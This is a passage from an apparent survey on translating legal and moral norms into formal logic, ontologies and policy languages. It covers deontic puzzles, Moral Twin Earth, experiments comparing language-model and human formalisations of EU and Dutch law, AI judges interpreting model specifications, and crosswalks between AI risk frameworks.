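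Defeasible logic repairs the translation if the original makes clear which norms take priority. Robaldo and Pozzato study conflicts where the original does not. Their ontology lets a program reason about two incompatible norms when neither clearly takes priority, but someone still has to choose which one to break.

### Duties that arise when someone breaks a duty

Many rules state what to do if someone breaks another rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such rules are hard to formalise. Steen and Fuenmayor use this version of his puzzle:

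1. You ought to go and help your neighbours.
2. If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming.
3. If you don't go, you ought not to tell them you are coming.
4. You don't go.

The statements are consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal situation, and obligations can't conflict. Here *h* means helping and *t* means telling. The versions below all contain O*h* and ¬*h* but formalise the two conditional norms differently.

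| Version | If you go | If you don't go | Verdict for someone who stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | contradiction |
| wide | O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | tell them you are coming |
| narrow | h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | don't tell them |
| conditional | O(t/h) | O(¬t/¬h) | don't tell them |

In the wide version, you help in every ideal situation, and if you help, you tell, so telling is obligatory even though you are staying at home. The third statement adds nothing, because "if you don't help, you don't tell" is automatically true in situations where you help. The mixed version has the same obligation to tell, but its last norm also creates an obligation not to tell.

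The narrow version gives the right verdict but makes the second statement redundant, because in classical logic "if you go, then X" is true for any X when you don't go. It also follows that if you go, you ought to steal your neighbours' car.

The conditional version avoids these problems by using the operator O(*t*/*h*), which means that *t* is obligatory given *h*. Logics with this operator are designed for such norms, although Steen and Fuenmayor note that no logic solves all the known puzzles about obligation.

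The facts also need careful translation. Steen and Fuenmayor report that a theorem prover found their narrow version contradictory, although the formulas in the table are consistent. This is probably because the prover treated "you don't go" as true in every situation, including the ideal ones, in which you do go.

The sales contract in Lam and Hashmi has a practical example. The supplier must replace damaged goods within three working days, or else refund the purchaser and pay a $1,000 penalty. Lam and Hashmi use an operator, ⊗, that puts duties in order:

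replace ⊗ refund and pay

The second duty takes effect if the supplier breaks the first. An engineer whose language has no operator for this might write O(replace ∨ refund and pay). If the supplier then chooses to pay because it is cheaper, this counts as a breach with compensation under the original but as full compliance under the translation. The difference matters if, for example, another clause lets the purchaser end the contract after three breaches.

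When a contract makes clear whether a payment is a penalty for breaking a duty or the price of an alternative, the ⊗ operator preserves the difference. But some contracts don't make this clear, and then the translator has to interpret them.

### Legal definitions that overlap

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, defines "personal data" as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. California's consumer privacy law defines "personal information" to include information that can reasonably be linked to a household, and excludes much publicly available information. Suppose a company must show people the data it holds about them:

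- EU schema: O show(x) ↔ personalData(x) ∧ requested(x)
- California schema: O show(x) ↔ personalInformation(x) ∧ requested(x)

| Data | EU definition | California definition |
|---|---|---|
| a customer's email address | covered | covered |
| a homeowner's name, from a public land register | covered | generally not covered |
| a household's water use, linked to nobody in particular | may not be covered | covered |

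If an engineer treats the two terms as equivalent, the duty changes in the second row and may change in the third. Software can easily make this mistake. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a legal ontology, modelled partly on LKIF Core, whose builders merged a new term with an existing one if the similarity between the two terms' embeddings was above 0.85. Embeddings reflect how people use words, and people often use "personal data" and "personal information" interchangeably. In the check of research topics described earlier, many pairs above this threshold were not equivalent, although the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

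A richer schema can keep both definitions as separate terms, which preserves the verdicts if the database also records where each item came from and whom it concerns. A company that wants one rule for everyone must still choose what that rule covers. Even the apparently safe option of showing people everything that either definition covers could let one household member see information about another.

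### What counts as what

Abstract norms need further rules before they apply to concrete cases. Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues (2006), in *Ontological Aspects of the Implementation of Norms in Agent-Based Electronic Institutions*, argue that each institution uses its own ontology to relate abstract norms to those cases. Two institutions can therefore adopt the same norm and implement it differently.

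An example from this line of research is a regional ban on vehicles in parks. Suppose bicycles count as vehicles in Northtown but not in Southtown. The rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C":

- Original: in Northtown, a bicycle counts as a vehicle
- Translation: bicycle(x) → vehicle(x)

Steen and Fuenmayor's translation turns counts-as rules into plain "if–then" statements like this one. If the region puts both towns' rules in one database and loses the context, someone who cycles through a park in Southtown breaks the ban. The error can also spread to other laws. If a tax law covers all vehicles, cyclists in both towns owe the tax.

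The engineer can fix this by adding the town and the purpose to the rule, for example with a class "vehicle under Northtown's park rules". But if a third town adopts the ban and has no rule about electric scooters, copying Northtown's rules would settle whether the ban covers them, and that decision belongs to the third town.

### Parties and deadlines

In Sileno and colleagues' library example, a duty has a holder, a counterparty, an action, an item and a deadline. An engineer has to split the duty into links between pairs of things, as with the statements about drugs and genes. Suppose Ann must return a novel to the city library by 1 March and an atlas to the university library by 1 May. A careless translation attaches everything to Ann:

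- mustReturn(Ann, novel), mustReturn(Ann, atlas)
- owes(Ann, city library), owes(Ann, university library)
- deadline(Ann, 1 March), deadline(Ann, 1 May)

Ann returns the atlas on 1 April, which is on time under the original rule. But the translation no longer shows which deadline belongs to which book, so a program that uses the earlier deadline will treat her as late. Making each duty an individual with its own links, as in the drug data, solves the problem completely if the original states all the parts of each duty.

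Numbers can get separated from their meaning in the same way. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues describe an ODRL policy that limits the size of a 3D scan to 1920, 1080 and 50, with no way to mark which limit applies to the width, the height or the depth. If a program applies all three limits to the width, it will reject any scan wider than 50.

Other vocabularies have too few roles for the parties to a duty. ODRL has two general roles, the assigner and the assignee. Kebede and colleagues note that the assigner could be the author of the policy or the person the duty is owed to. If a hospital's policy requires a carer to visit a patient, it may matter whether the hospital or the patient can excuse the carer from a visit. One of the logics that Steen and Fuenmayor translate into doesn't yet support naming the person who has a duty, so "Ben ought to return the book" becomes "the book ought to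 be returned".

A duty with several holders is ambiguous even when the policy names them all. Bonatti and colleagues point out that ODRL doesn't specify whether the holders must act together, whether each must act separately, or whether it is enough for one to act. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have a duty to pay before they watch a film, and only Ann pays. The duty is fulfilled if it is enough for one holder to pay, but not under the other two readings. It is also unclear whether one payment covers one viewing or all of them.

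Duties that fall due after the permitted action cause a different problem. For example, a rule may allow a company to collect personal data but require it to delete the data within a month. ODRL describes a duty inside a permission as a precondition, so on the most direct reading the company must delete the data before collecting it, which is impossible. A language with explicit times can express the intended rule. But if a policy's author never decided whether a payment covers one viewing or many, no notation can recover the answer.

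### Values in one ontology

Value terms such as fairness and loyalty are harder to translate than duties, because people disagree about which actions they apply to. De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano (2022), in *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology*, formalised two psychological theories of values as modules of one ontology, ValueNet. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, including power, security, benevolence and universalism, arranged in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, has five main foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

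Both modules align with the general ontology DOLCE, so a program can use them together. But that does not make any value in one theory equivalent to a value in the other, and the two theories can use the same word for different things. In Schwartz's survey, "authority" means the right to lead or command, and is part of the value of power. In Moral Foundations Theory, it is mainly about respect for leaders and traditions, which is closer to Schwartz's conformity and tradition. If a program labels speeches that appeal to authority, a speech urging people to obey a judge fits the Moral Foundations sense, while one urging them to seek high office fits Schwartz's.

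Fairness has no single counterpart either. Schwartz's universalism includes equality and social justice, but the fairness foundation also covers cheating and giving people what they have earned. In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues split the foundation into equality and proportionality, the two standards behind Alice and Bob's disagreement over pay.

A richer ontology can include both kinds of fairness, just as it can include two definitions of personal data. Legal definitions have an official text to check, but someone who wrote only "be fair" may not have had either kind of fairness in mind.

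### Moral Twin Earth

Two natural ways to find the counterpart of a moral word are to look for a word that applies to the same actions and to look for one that plays the same role in people's decisions. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment in the early 1990s in which these methods give different answers.

They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. Most philosophers agree that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth said "water is H₂O" and a local said "water is XYZ", they would not disagree, because they would be talking about different liquids.

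Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, proposed that moral words work in a similar way, with "good" referring to whatever natural property causally regulates how people use the word. Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine that on Earth this property fits a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel more guilt and less sympathy, and the property that regulates their moral words fits a theory of strict duties instead. Both groups use "right" to judge actions and are normally inclined to do what they call right.

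Boyd's theory implies that the two words refer to different properties, so the groups would not actually be disagreeing, as in the case of water. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong, because the groups seem to disagree about what is right. They conclude that the theory is false.

The thought experiment also raises a problem for translating rules. Suppose a rule from Moral Twin Earth is "do what is right", and an agent on Earth could save five people by killing one:

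| How to translate "right" | Rule on Earth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| by what it applies to | follow the strict duties | don't kill |
| by its role in decisions | do what Earth calls right | kill |

Matching terms by what they apply to preserves the verdicts, but the agent on Earth then follows a standard that nobody there calls "right". If the terms are matched by role instead, the word keeps its authority but the verdict is reversed.

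David Copp replied that we can reasonably translate the twins' word as "right" even if the two words don't mean exactly the same thing. This explains why the translation seems natural, but it also means that a good everyday translation can change what a rule requires. Other philosophers accept that the meanings differ and say the disagreement is practical, because the two groups want to do incompatible things or are arguing about how people should use the word.

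Mark van Roojen and others defend realism by arguing that some properties are more natural candidates for a word to refer to than others. Both groups could then refer to the same moral property, with at least one of them often wrong about which actions have it. If so, matching by role would also preserve what the word refers to, but not the twins' verdicts. Ralph Wedgwood argued that a moral word's role in practical reasoning determines what it refers to, which also favours matching by role. Janice Dowell doubts the evidence for the whole argument, because competence in our own language doesn't make us good judges of what people on an imaginary planet mean.

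These replies matter less to an engineer than to a philosopher of language, because an engineer can use the rule's purpose to choose between the two methods. If a charity's founder wants its money divided "fairly" and explains that this means equally, the new system should preserve those verdicts, even if its own users call something else fair. If a treaty requires "fair trials" and its drafters expected courts to develop the standard, matching by role is better. An ontology can represent either choice, but the meanings of the two words can't settle which one the rule's drafters would want.

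## Experiments that compare several formalisations of the same rule

Worked examples can show how a rule changes when someone restates it, but not how often this happens. Researchers can investigate the frequency by having several people or programs formalise the same rule independently, then looking for cases where their versions give different verdicts.

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, by Julius Vernie and Matthias Grabmair. They had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law, on subjects such as data protection, unfair contract terms, AI and state aid. Each provision determines the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract term is unfair or whether a person has a right to erasure.

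### How the comparison works

Each formalisation is a tree with the legal conclusion at the top and checkable facts at the bottom. The nodes in between combine the ones below them with "and", "or" or the negation of either. A formalisation is therefore a function that takes true-or-false facts and returns yes or no.

Vernie and Grabmair explain their method with an invented provision. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The provision then lists two grounds for deletion, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, without stating whether one is enough or both are necessary. Write *b* for the legal basis, *p* for the expired period and *e* for the erasure request. Two formalisers could write:

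- Version A: may keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
- Version B: may keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

Version B also divides the erasure request into two channels through which people can make one.

To compare the versions, a program needs a common set of inputs. A language model first groups the nodes that express the same concept. The shared interface is then the set of deepest nodes that both trees contain, here *b*, *p* and *e*. The comparison ignores everything below the interface, including B's two channels, so "the person has requested erasure" becomes a true-or-false input.

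Coverage measures how much of the two trees the comparison includes. All five of A's nodes and five of B's seven are on or above the interface. The pair's coverage is the geometric mean of these two shares, √(5/5 × 5/7) ≈ 0.85.

A solver then looks for inputs on which the versions disagree:

| Legal basis | Period expired | Erasure requested | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | may keep | may keep |
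| yes | yes | no | may not keep | may keep |
| yes | no | yes | may not keep | may keep |
| yes | yes | yes | may not keep | may not keep |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | may not keep | may not keep |

The solver outputs minimal disagreement patterns. Each pattern is a set of facts that guarantees a disagreement whatever else is true. It is minimal because removing any fact would lose that guarantee. This example has two such patterns, the second and third rows. If the trees had ten more inputs that didn't affect these rows, each pattern would omit them and so cover 1,024 cases.

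Finally, a language model turns selected patterns into short stories that a lawyer can judge. In the story for the second row, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records expired last month, but the patient has not asked for erasure. The lawyer judges whether the hospital may keep the records.

### When agreement means nothing

Two versions can appear to agree when coverage is low, however different they are. If the language model had matched only the top nodes of A and B, the interface would contain just the conclusion, "may keep", and the solver would compare that conclusion with itself. Coverage would be √(1/5 × 1/7) ≈ 0.17. In the experiment, 97% of the pairs with coverage below 0.2 came out as equivalent, as did 89% of those below 0.4. Vernie and Grabmair therefore left out pairs below 0.4.

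This threshold doesn't fully remove the problem. Suppose the language model had matched the top nodes, the legal basis and the node "a ground for deletion applies", but neither of the two grounds. Both versions would then become "a legal basis and no ground for deletion", and the solver would find no disagreement. Yet the coverage would be √(3/5 × 3/7) ≈ 0.51, above the threshold.

### Half of the pairs disagreed

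The experiment had 90 formalisations, nine for each of ten provisions. Pairing those of the same provision gave 36 pairs per provision and 360 in total. Of these, 304 reached the coverage threshold, and about half of those were equivalent. The rest of the 304 gave different verdicts on at least one combination of facts, with between 1 and 58,283 disagreement patterns per pair.

Coverage barely predicted how many patterns a pair would have (rank correlation +0.09). Even in the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, 58% disagreed somewhere. Trees with more concepts in common may be more alike, but the solver can also examine more of the places where they could differ, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

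These figures don't measure how often two versions would disagree in practice. A pair counts as different even if its versions disagree on only one rare combination of facts, and the solver treats the facts as independent, so some of the combinations it finds may be impossible. The pairs also overlap, because each formalisation belongs to eight of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions differed from the others in 71% of their pairs, compared with 32% for Qwen 3.5's. Vernie and Grabmair warn against reading this as a ranking of quality. A correct formalisation would differ from eight others that shared a mistake.

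### An ambiguous ban and an encoding error

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as the shape of a face, to infer a person's race. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In one of the generated stories, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces.

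Four models' formalisations allow the system, treating law enforcement as an exemption in its own right. Four others prohibit it, exempting law enforcement only if the data was lawfully acquired. The ninth formalisation did not contain this choice. People also disagree about the clause. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exemption, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading.

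Each model formalised the provision only once, so the even split does not show that any of them would produce the same reading again. If each of the eight had picked a reading at random, four against four would have been the most likely result, with a probability of 27%. Several attempts by each model would show whether its reading is stable.

The second story is about Maria, whose gym contract limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The manager wrote the wording when Maria joined, and cannot prove that she negotiated it. EU law on unfair terms covers only terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. A term always counts as not negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. A business that claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it.

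Kimi K2.5's version treats a term as unfair only if the business both drafted it in advance and failed to prove that it was negotiated. The manager improvised Maria's clause, so it isn't unfair under this version. Either condition is enough in the versions by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, which classify the clause as unfair. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version an error, because the rule about proof protects consumers rather than adding a condition they must meet.

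GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 also both mistakenly use the test about drafting in advance to define "not individually negotiated", although the law gives it only as one situation that always counts. Comparing their versions can't reveal this mistake, and GLM's version still gives the right verdict on Maria's clause. If all nine models made the same error, none of the 36 pairs would show it, and if eight made it, the only correct version would look like the odd one out.

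The models could plausibly have made the same mistakes, because they had only the text of each article, without the definitions, guidelines and court decisions a lawyer would consult.

### Similar structure, different verdicts

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compares machine-made formalisations with official ones. The Dutch government has a website where people can check whether they need a permit for activities that affect the environment. The website uses decision models, which are networks of small tables that turn a user's answers into a result. Graus had GPT-5.1 write its own versions of 95 of these models from the legal text.

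In the main tests, GPT-5.1 received a list of each official model's inputs and outputs, so nobody had to match concepts afterwards. Graus could run 58 of the models on every combination of inputs, 13,080 combinations in total. On average, GPT-5.1's versions gave the official result for 51% of a model's input combinations, or 53% when the prompt also labelled who does what in the legal text. Some official models were poor tests because they contained a dummy input instead of real decision logic. Leaving those out raised agreement for one of the two types of model from 43% to 57%.

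Structural similarity to the official version was a poor predictor of whether a generated version would give the same results. Of the generated versions with a similar structure, 36% agreed with the official one on fewer than half of the combinations. Of the versions that agreed on at least half, 39% had a different structure. A version of the rules on wind turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity but gave the official result only 30% of the time. A version of the rules on alarm systems scored 0.37 but gave the official result every time. It had two decision tables instead of nine, because most of the official tables only passed information along or made checks that could not fail.

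Another of the official models shows how this can happen. Someone building a wind turbine must notify the authorities if four conditions are all true: it generates electricity, its rotor is more than two metres across, it doesn't belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and it isn't in the North Sea. Replacing "and" with "or" leaves the network's structure unchanged, but the duty then applies in 15 of the 16 possible combinations of true and false conditions instead of 1, and the two versions agree on only 2.

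The measure of structure is based only on whether each node is an input, a decision or an output, so its weak link with the results is not very surprising. Vernie and Grabmair matched nodes by meaning and still found that shared structure did not predict agreement.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.1 formalised each law five times, with a different worked example in the prompt each time, and could get the same law right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Taking the best of the five attempts, 19 of the 58 models matched the official one completely and 29 matched it on at least 90% of combinations.

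### Leaving out the wrong detail

Formalisers can also go wrong before they write any logic, when they decide which details to represent. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent draft scenarios, rules and facts from articles of the GDPR, and four others check them. People then reviewed 120 of the results. The failures came mainly from choices about what to represent, and automated checks did not reliably detect these failures.

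In one scenario, a manufacturer hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. The law lets the provider process the operators' medical data for this purpose. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for details such as anxiety scores. The formalisation treated the whole health programme as one unit, so the provider's exemption also covered the personnel department. In symbols, it used lawful(data) where the law requires lawful(data, organisation, purpose).

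Another formalisation concerned people's right to receive a copy of their data in a form they can take elsewhere. It made an identity check a condition of having the right, so a customer still waiting for the check did not have it. A company may need to check who someone is before handing over the data, but the person already has the right before the check.

In a third case, the rules were sound but the extracted facts were wrong. The question was whether a company could change its consent form so that the advertising box was already ticked. The facts described the existing form, where the box was empty, so the rules could permit a change that the law forbids.

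Nguyen and colleagues chose the 120 samples for their apparent clarity and high scores in the automated checks. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often formalisations fail, but they show that serious errors can remain in apparently straightforward cases.

People can miss such errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four statements that a language model from January 2024 turned into code. Three of the translations were wrong, but the researchers accepted them as correct and found the errors only while preparing the paper. For example, the code for a rule about a satellite and the International Space Station measured distance along the Earth's surface, so an object 400 kilometres directly above a point would be at zero distance from it. Newer models translate better, but code with this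 kind of error still runs and looks plausible.

### Three lawyers and one copyright act

Human formalisers also produce different versions. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded parts of the country's copyright act in a logical language with obligations and exceptions. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright. In the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then worked alone on three other sections. A program measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common:

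| Average overlap between two coders | First week | After agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

The meeting probably helped, but the coders worked on different sections each week, which may explain some of the change. Much of the original difference was in notation, since tidying meant standardising names and correcting faulty rules.

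The figures also understate how much the coders agreed, because the program compared text. It counted "if A or B, then C" as different from the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although both versions always give the same verdict. The coders also differed in their terms, with one using a single term for "research or study" and another using separate terms. This makes no difference in an exception that covers both, but would matter if another rule covered only one.

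At least one difference affected meaning. The act lists matters that people "shall" consider when deciding whether a use of a work is fair. One of the three coders included the matters but left out the obligation to consider them. The experiment did not measure how often such differences would change a verdict.

### AI models that read the same rules differently

Some value specifications are written only in ordinary language. AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and developers use other models to judge whether responses comply. Each judging model has to interpret the rules.

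Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's complete specification and asked them to judge 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and o3 in 36%. On average, two judges agreed 72% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who each picked 40% of the responses at random would agree 52% of the time. A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

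(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

One disputed response was a homeschool science course that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. The judges disagreed about whether a duty to be accurate covers omissions. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements were about interpretation, like this one, rather than oversights. But they had designed their scenarios to bring values into conflict, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests.

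He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Five open models judged responses against 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of them.

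However, unanimity among five judges is a strict test. If each judge independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, the panel would split on half of the conversations, even though any two judges would agree on 77% of them.

He and colleagues also told the judges how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly or broadly. This usually reduced disagreement on the five rules they tested, which suggests that some of it came from ambiguity about how to read the text. But less disagreement doesn't mean the answers were more accurate, since an instruction that made every judge answer "yes" would also remove all disagreement.

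The choice of judge can greatly change a model's measured behaviour. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges checked the same 40 GPT-4o responses against the hard constraints in the model's own specification and found violations in 9, 14 and 17 of them. Judges sometimes agree more closely. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested judges on human rights violations, and the kappa for ChatGPT and Gemini was 0.69, rising to 0.77 when the prompt included examples. The kappas of 0.42 for a company's specification and 0.69 for human rights do not show that human rights are easier to interpret, because they come from different sets of cases.

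Even a single judge model can interpret one rule in two ways. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification, first one rule at a time and then all together. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this as a violation of the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but not when given all 57.

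Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the verdicts were nearly always more lenient in the full set. Copying a rule word for word into a longer rulebook could therefore change how an AI judge applies it.

Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict on a set of rules with its separate verdicts on each rule. These conflicted in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Chance errors could explain part of that increase. If each separate verdict had a 1% chance of being a false alarm, 57 of them would include at least one false alarm 44% of the time. The rule-by-rule comparison does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the surrounding rules affect how a judge reads each rule.

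### Ambiguity, mistakes and bad matches

When two formalisations of a rule disagree, the original rule may be ambiguous, a formaliser may have made a mistake, or the program that matched their concepts may have paired some wrongly. Only someone with authority over the rule can settle an ambiguity, while an engineer can correct the other two problems.

| Experiment | Can bad matching affect the result? | Can it separate ambiguity from mistakes? |
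|---|---|---|
| *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* | yes, by an unknown amount | only if an expert examines each case |
| Graus | no, the inputs are the same | no, it finds departures from the official version, but the law may allow some of them |
| Nguyen and colleagues | no, there is no matching | partly, experts identify mistakes, but no two first-round reviewers saw the same sample |
| Australian coders | yes, the program matches only text | only if an expert compares the versions |
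| Zhang and colleagues | no, there is no matching | only if someone reads the judges' reasons |
| Liao and colleagues | no, there is no matching | partly, by changing the judge and the rules in turn |

In the last experiment, training the judge and rewriting the rules each reduced the conflicts between verdicts. Liao and colleagues conclude that the judge and the rules both contribute to these conflicts, but that it is hard to attribute a particular conflict to one or the other.

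A better design would combine features of these experiments. Each formaliser would encode the rule several times, which would show how much its versions vary. Using the same fixed inputs each time would make matching unnecessary. Several experts would then judge the disputed cases independently. If they agreed, a version that gave a different verdict would probably contain a mistake, whereas disagreement among them would probably mean that the rule itself is ambiguous.

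### Why there is no benchmark for matching norms

Fixed inputs are not always possible, because an organisation that inherits two rulebooks has to match their concepts as they are. This kind of matching has no benchmark, and Vernie and Grabmair argue that building one would require resolving the ambiguity they study. Two lawyers could disagree about whether two nodes express the same concept because they disagree about what the law means.

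They measured consistency instead. Three language models each matched the formalisations of three provisions five times. The score was the number of pairings that appeared in all five runs divided by the number that appeared in at least one. Only Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on all three provisions, so they used it for the whole experiment. A consistent matcher can still repeat the same mistake. When they inspected Claude's matches by hand, most looked right, although it had not paired some nodes that they would have paired.

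A missed match can hide a real disagreement, as the hospital example showed, and a wrong match can create a false one. If the matcher compared version A with an exact copy but paired "legal basis" with "period expired" and vice versa, the solver would report disagreements between two identical rules.

A benchmark could record the answers of several lawyers and score a matcher by how many of them agreed with it, much as one version of the Conference reference uses the opinions of a crowd. This would measure how well the matcher reflects expert opinion, including disagreements among the experts. A benchmark could also take one formalisation, reword some nodes and split others, and test whether a matcher can match the altered nodes to the originals. The right answers would be certain, but the test would leave out the hardest cases, in which two formalisers have understood the law differently.

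## Mappings between rulebooks in professional use

Many organisations have to follow several overlapping rulebooks. A company that sells AI software might use a US risk framework, hold a certificate for an international standard and be subject to an EU law. It will want to know how much of one rulebook it has already covered by following another. Standards bodies and companies therefore publish mappings between rulebooks, which practitioners often call crosswalks.

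### Five relations between requirements

Many crosswalks show only that two requirements are related. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, hosts a crosswalk from its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It pairs the item on keeping an inventory of AI systems with five entries on documenting resources, such as data, tools and staff. A company could document all of these and still have no list of its AI systems.

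Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, point out that people who use such a mapping still have to read both documents. Their guidance, written for NIST, offers more informative styles of mapping. One of them uses five relations from set theory:

| Relation of requirement A to requirement B | Meaning | If you fully meet B, you meet |
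|---|---|---|
| equal | same content | all of A |
| subset of | B contains everything in A and more | all of A |
| superset of | A contains everything in B and more | part of A |
| intersects with | they share some content, and each has content the other lacks | part of A |
| no relationship | no shared content | none of A |

Euzenat's list lacked "intersects with", the relation the hospital needed to relate "needed for treatment" to "open case". But "intersects with" doesn't show which parts overlap, so a program cannot convert it into the style that records whether meeting one requirement helps to meet the other. That style also has a relation for requirements that contradict each other. If one rulebook requires a company to delete its logs after a month and another requires it to keep them for a year, the closest set relation is "intersects with".

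The mapper must also state a rationale for the comparison, which can be wording, meaning or results. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical NIST requirements, one about authorised "users" and the other about authorised "individuals". The requirements intersect in wording. They are equal in meaning if the two words mean the same thing in their own documents, and otherwise one may be a subset of the other. Under the third rationale, which NIST calls functional, the mapper compares what happens when someone carries out each requirement. This rationale comes closest to verdict preservation.

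### A count of one mapping

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) links NIST's AI framework to a large catalogue of controls, which are measures that organisations take to reduce risks. All of its entries have the functional rationale. Counting them by hand gives:

| Part of NIST's framework | Items | Entries | Equal | Subset | Intersects | Items with an equal control |
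|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern (policies, roles, culture) | 25 | 129 | 2 | 18 | 109 | 2 |
| Map (context and impacts) | 23 | 58 | 6 | 3 | 49 | 6 |
| Measure (tests and tracking) | 26 | 56 | 25 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Manage (responses to risks) | 17 | 66 | 13 | 3 | 50 | 13 |
| Total | 91 | 309 | 46 | 24 | 239 | 44 |

Only 15% of the entries are equal, and 77% are overlaps. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set relations mainly for documents with few overlaps, so the relations are least informative in a mapping like this one.

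The count by item is more favourable. Of the 91 items, 44 have an equal control and another 16 are subsets of a control, so a company that has the right control has covered them. The other 31 only overlap with controls. For example, the item on retiring AI systems safely overlaps with five controls, on subjects such as disposing of equipment and unsupported software. The mapping does not show whether a company that has all five has covered the item.

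Many of the catalogue's AI controls follow NIST's wording closely, and one repeats NIST's list of examples ("classifiers, generative models, recommenders"), so a mapping between two rulebooks by unconnected authors would probably have fewer equal entries.

Some of the entries marked "equal" are also doubtful. One equates an item about diversity in the workforce that manages AI risks with a control against AI systems that unfairly single out groups of people. A company could have a diverse team and a biased system, or the reverse. Another control, on identifying and tracking AI risks, is marked equal to both NIST's item on tracking risks and its item on evaluations with human subjects. If both entries were right, those two NIST items would be equal to each other, which they are not. A reasoner given both entries would infer that they are, which adds a new relation among NIST's own terms.

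Two rules can be correctly mapped as equal and still differ in legal force. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, and argues that most crosswalks neglect differences in legal status, in what the rules govern and in their concept of risk. A crosswalk that ignores these differences can fail without anyone noticing. For example, two documents may describe the same risk assessment, but one makes it a legal requirement while the other only recommends it.

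### How often expert mappers agree

*RegDivergence-101* (2026) comes closest to measuring agreement about norms. Two people labelled 101 pairs of rules on medicines and other life sciences from different jurisdictions, marking whether the rules agreed, diverged, or one jurisdiction was silent. They chose the same label for 90% of the pairs (kappa 0.85). Kappa was 0.98 for silence but only about 0.8 for agreement and divergence, so it was easier to see that a rule was missing than to decide whether two rules required the same thing. Checking the source papers settled six of the ten disputed pairs, and the other four remained borderline.

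Neither labeller had formal regulatory credentials. Specialists might agree more, or might notice differences that these two missed. The second labeller also worked from different instructions, which may have lowered agreement.

In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether each of 147 links between descriptions of cyberattacks and a standard catalogue of attack techniques was right, partly right or wrong. Their agreement was 0.67, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. They only had to judge existing links, which is probably easier than finding the right technique among hundreds.

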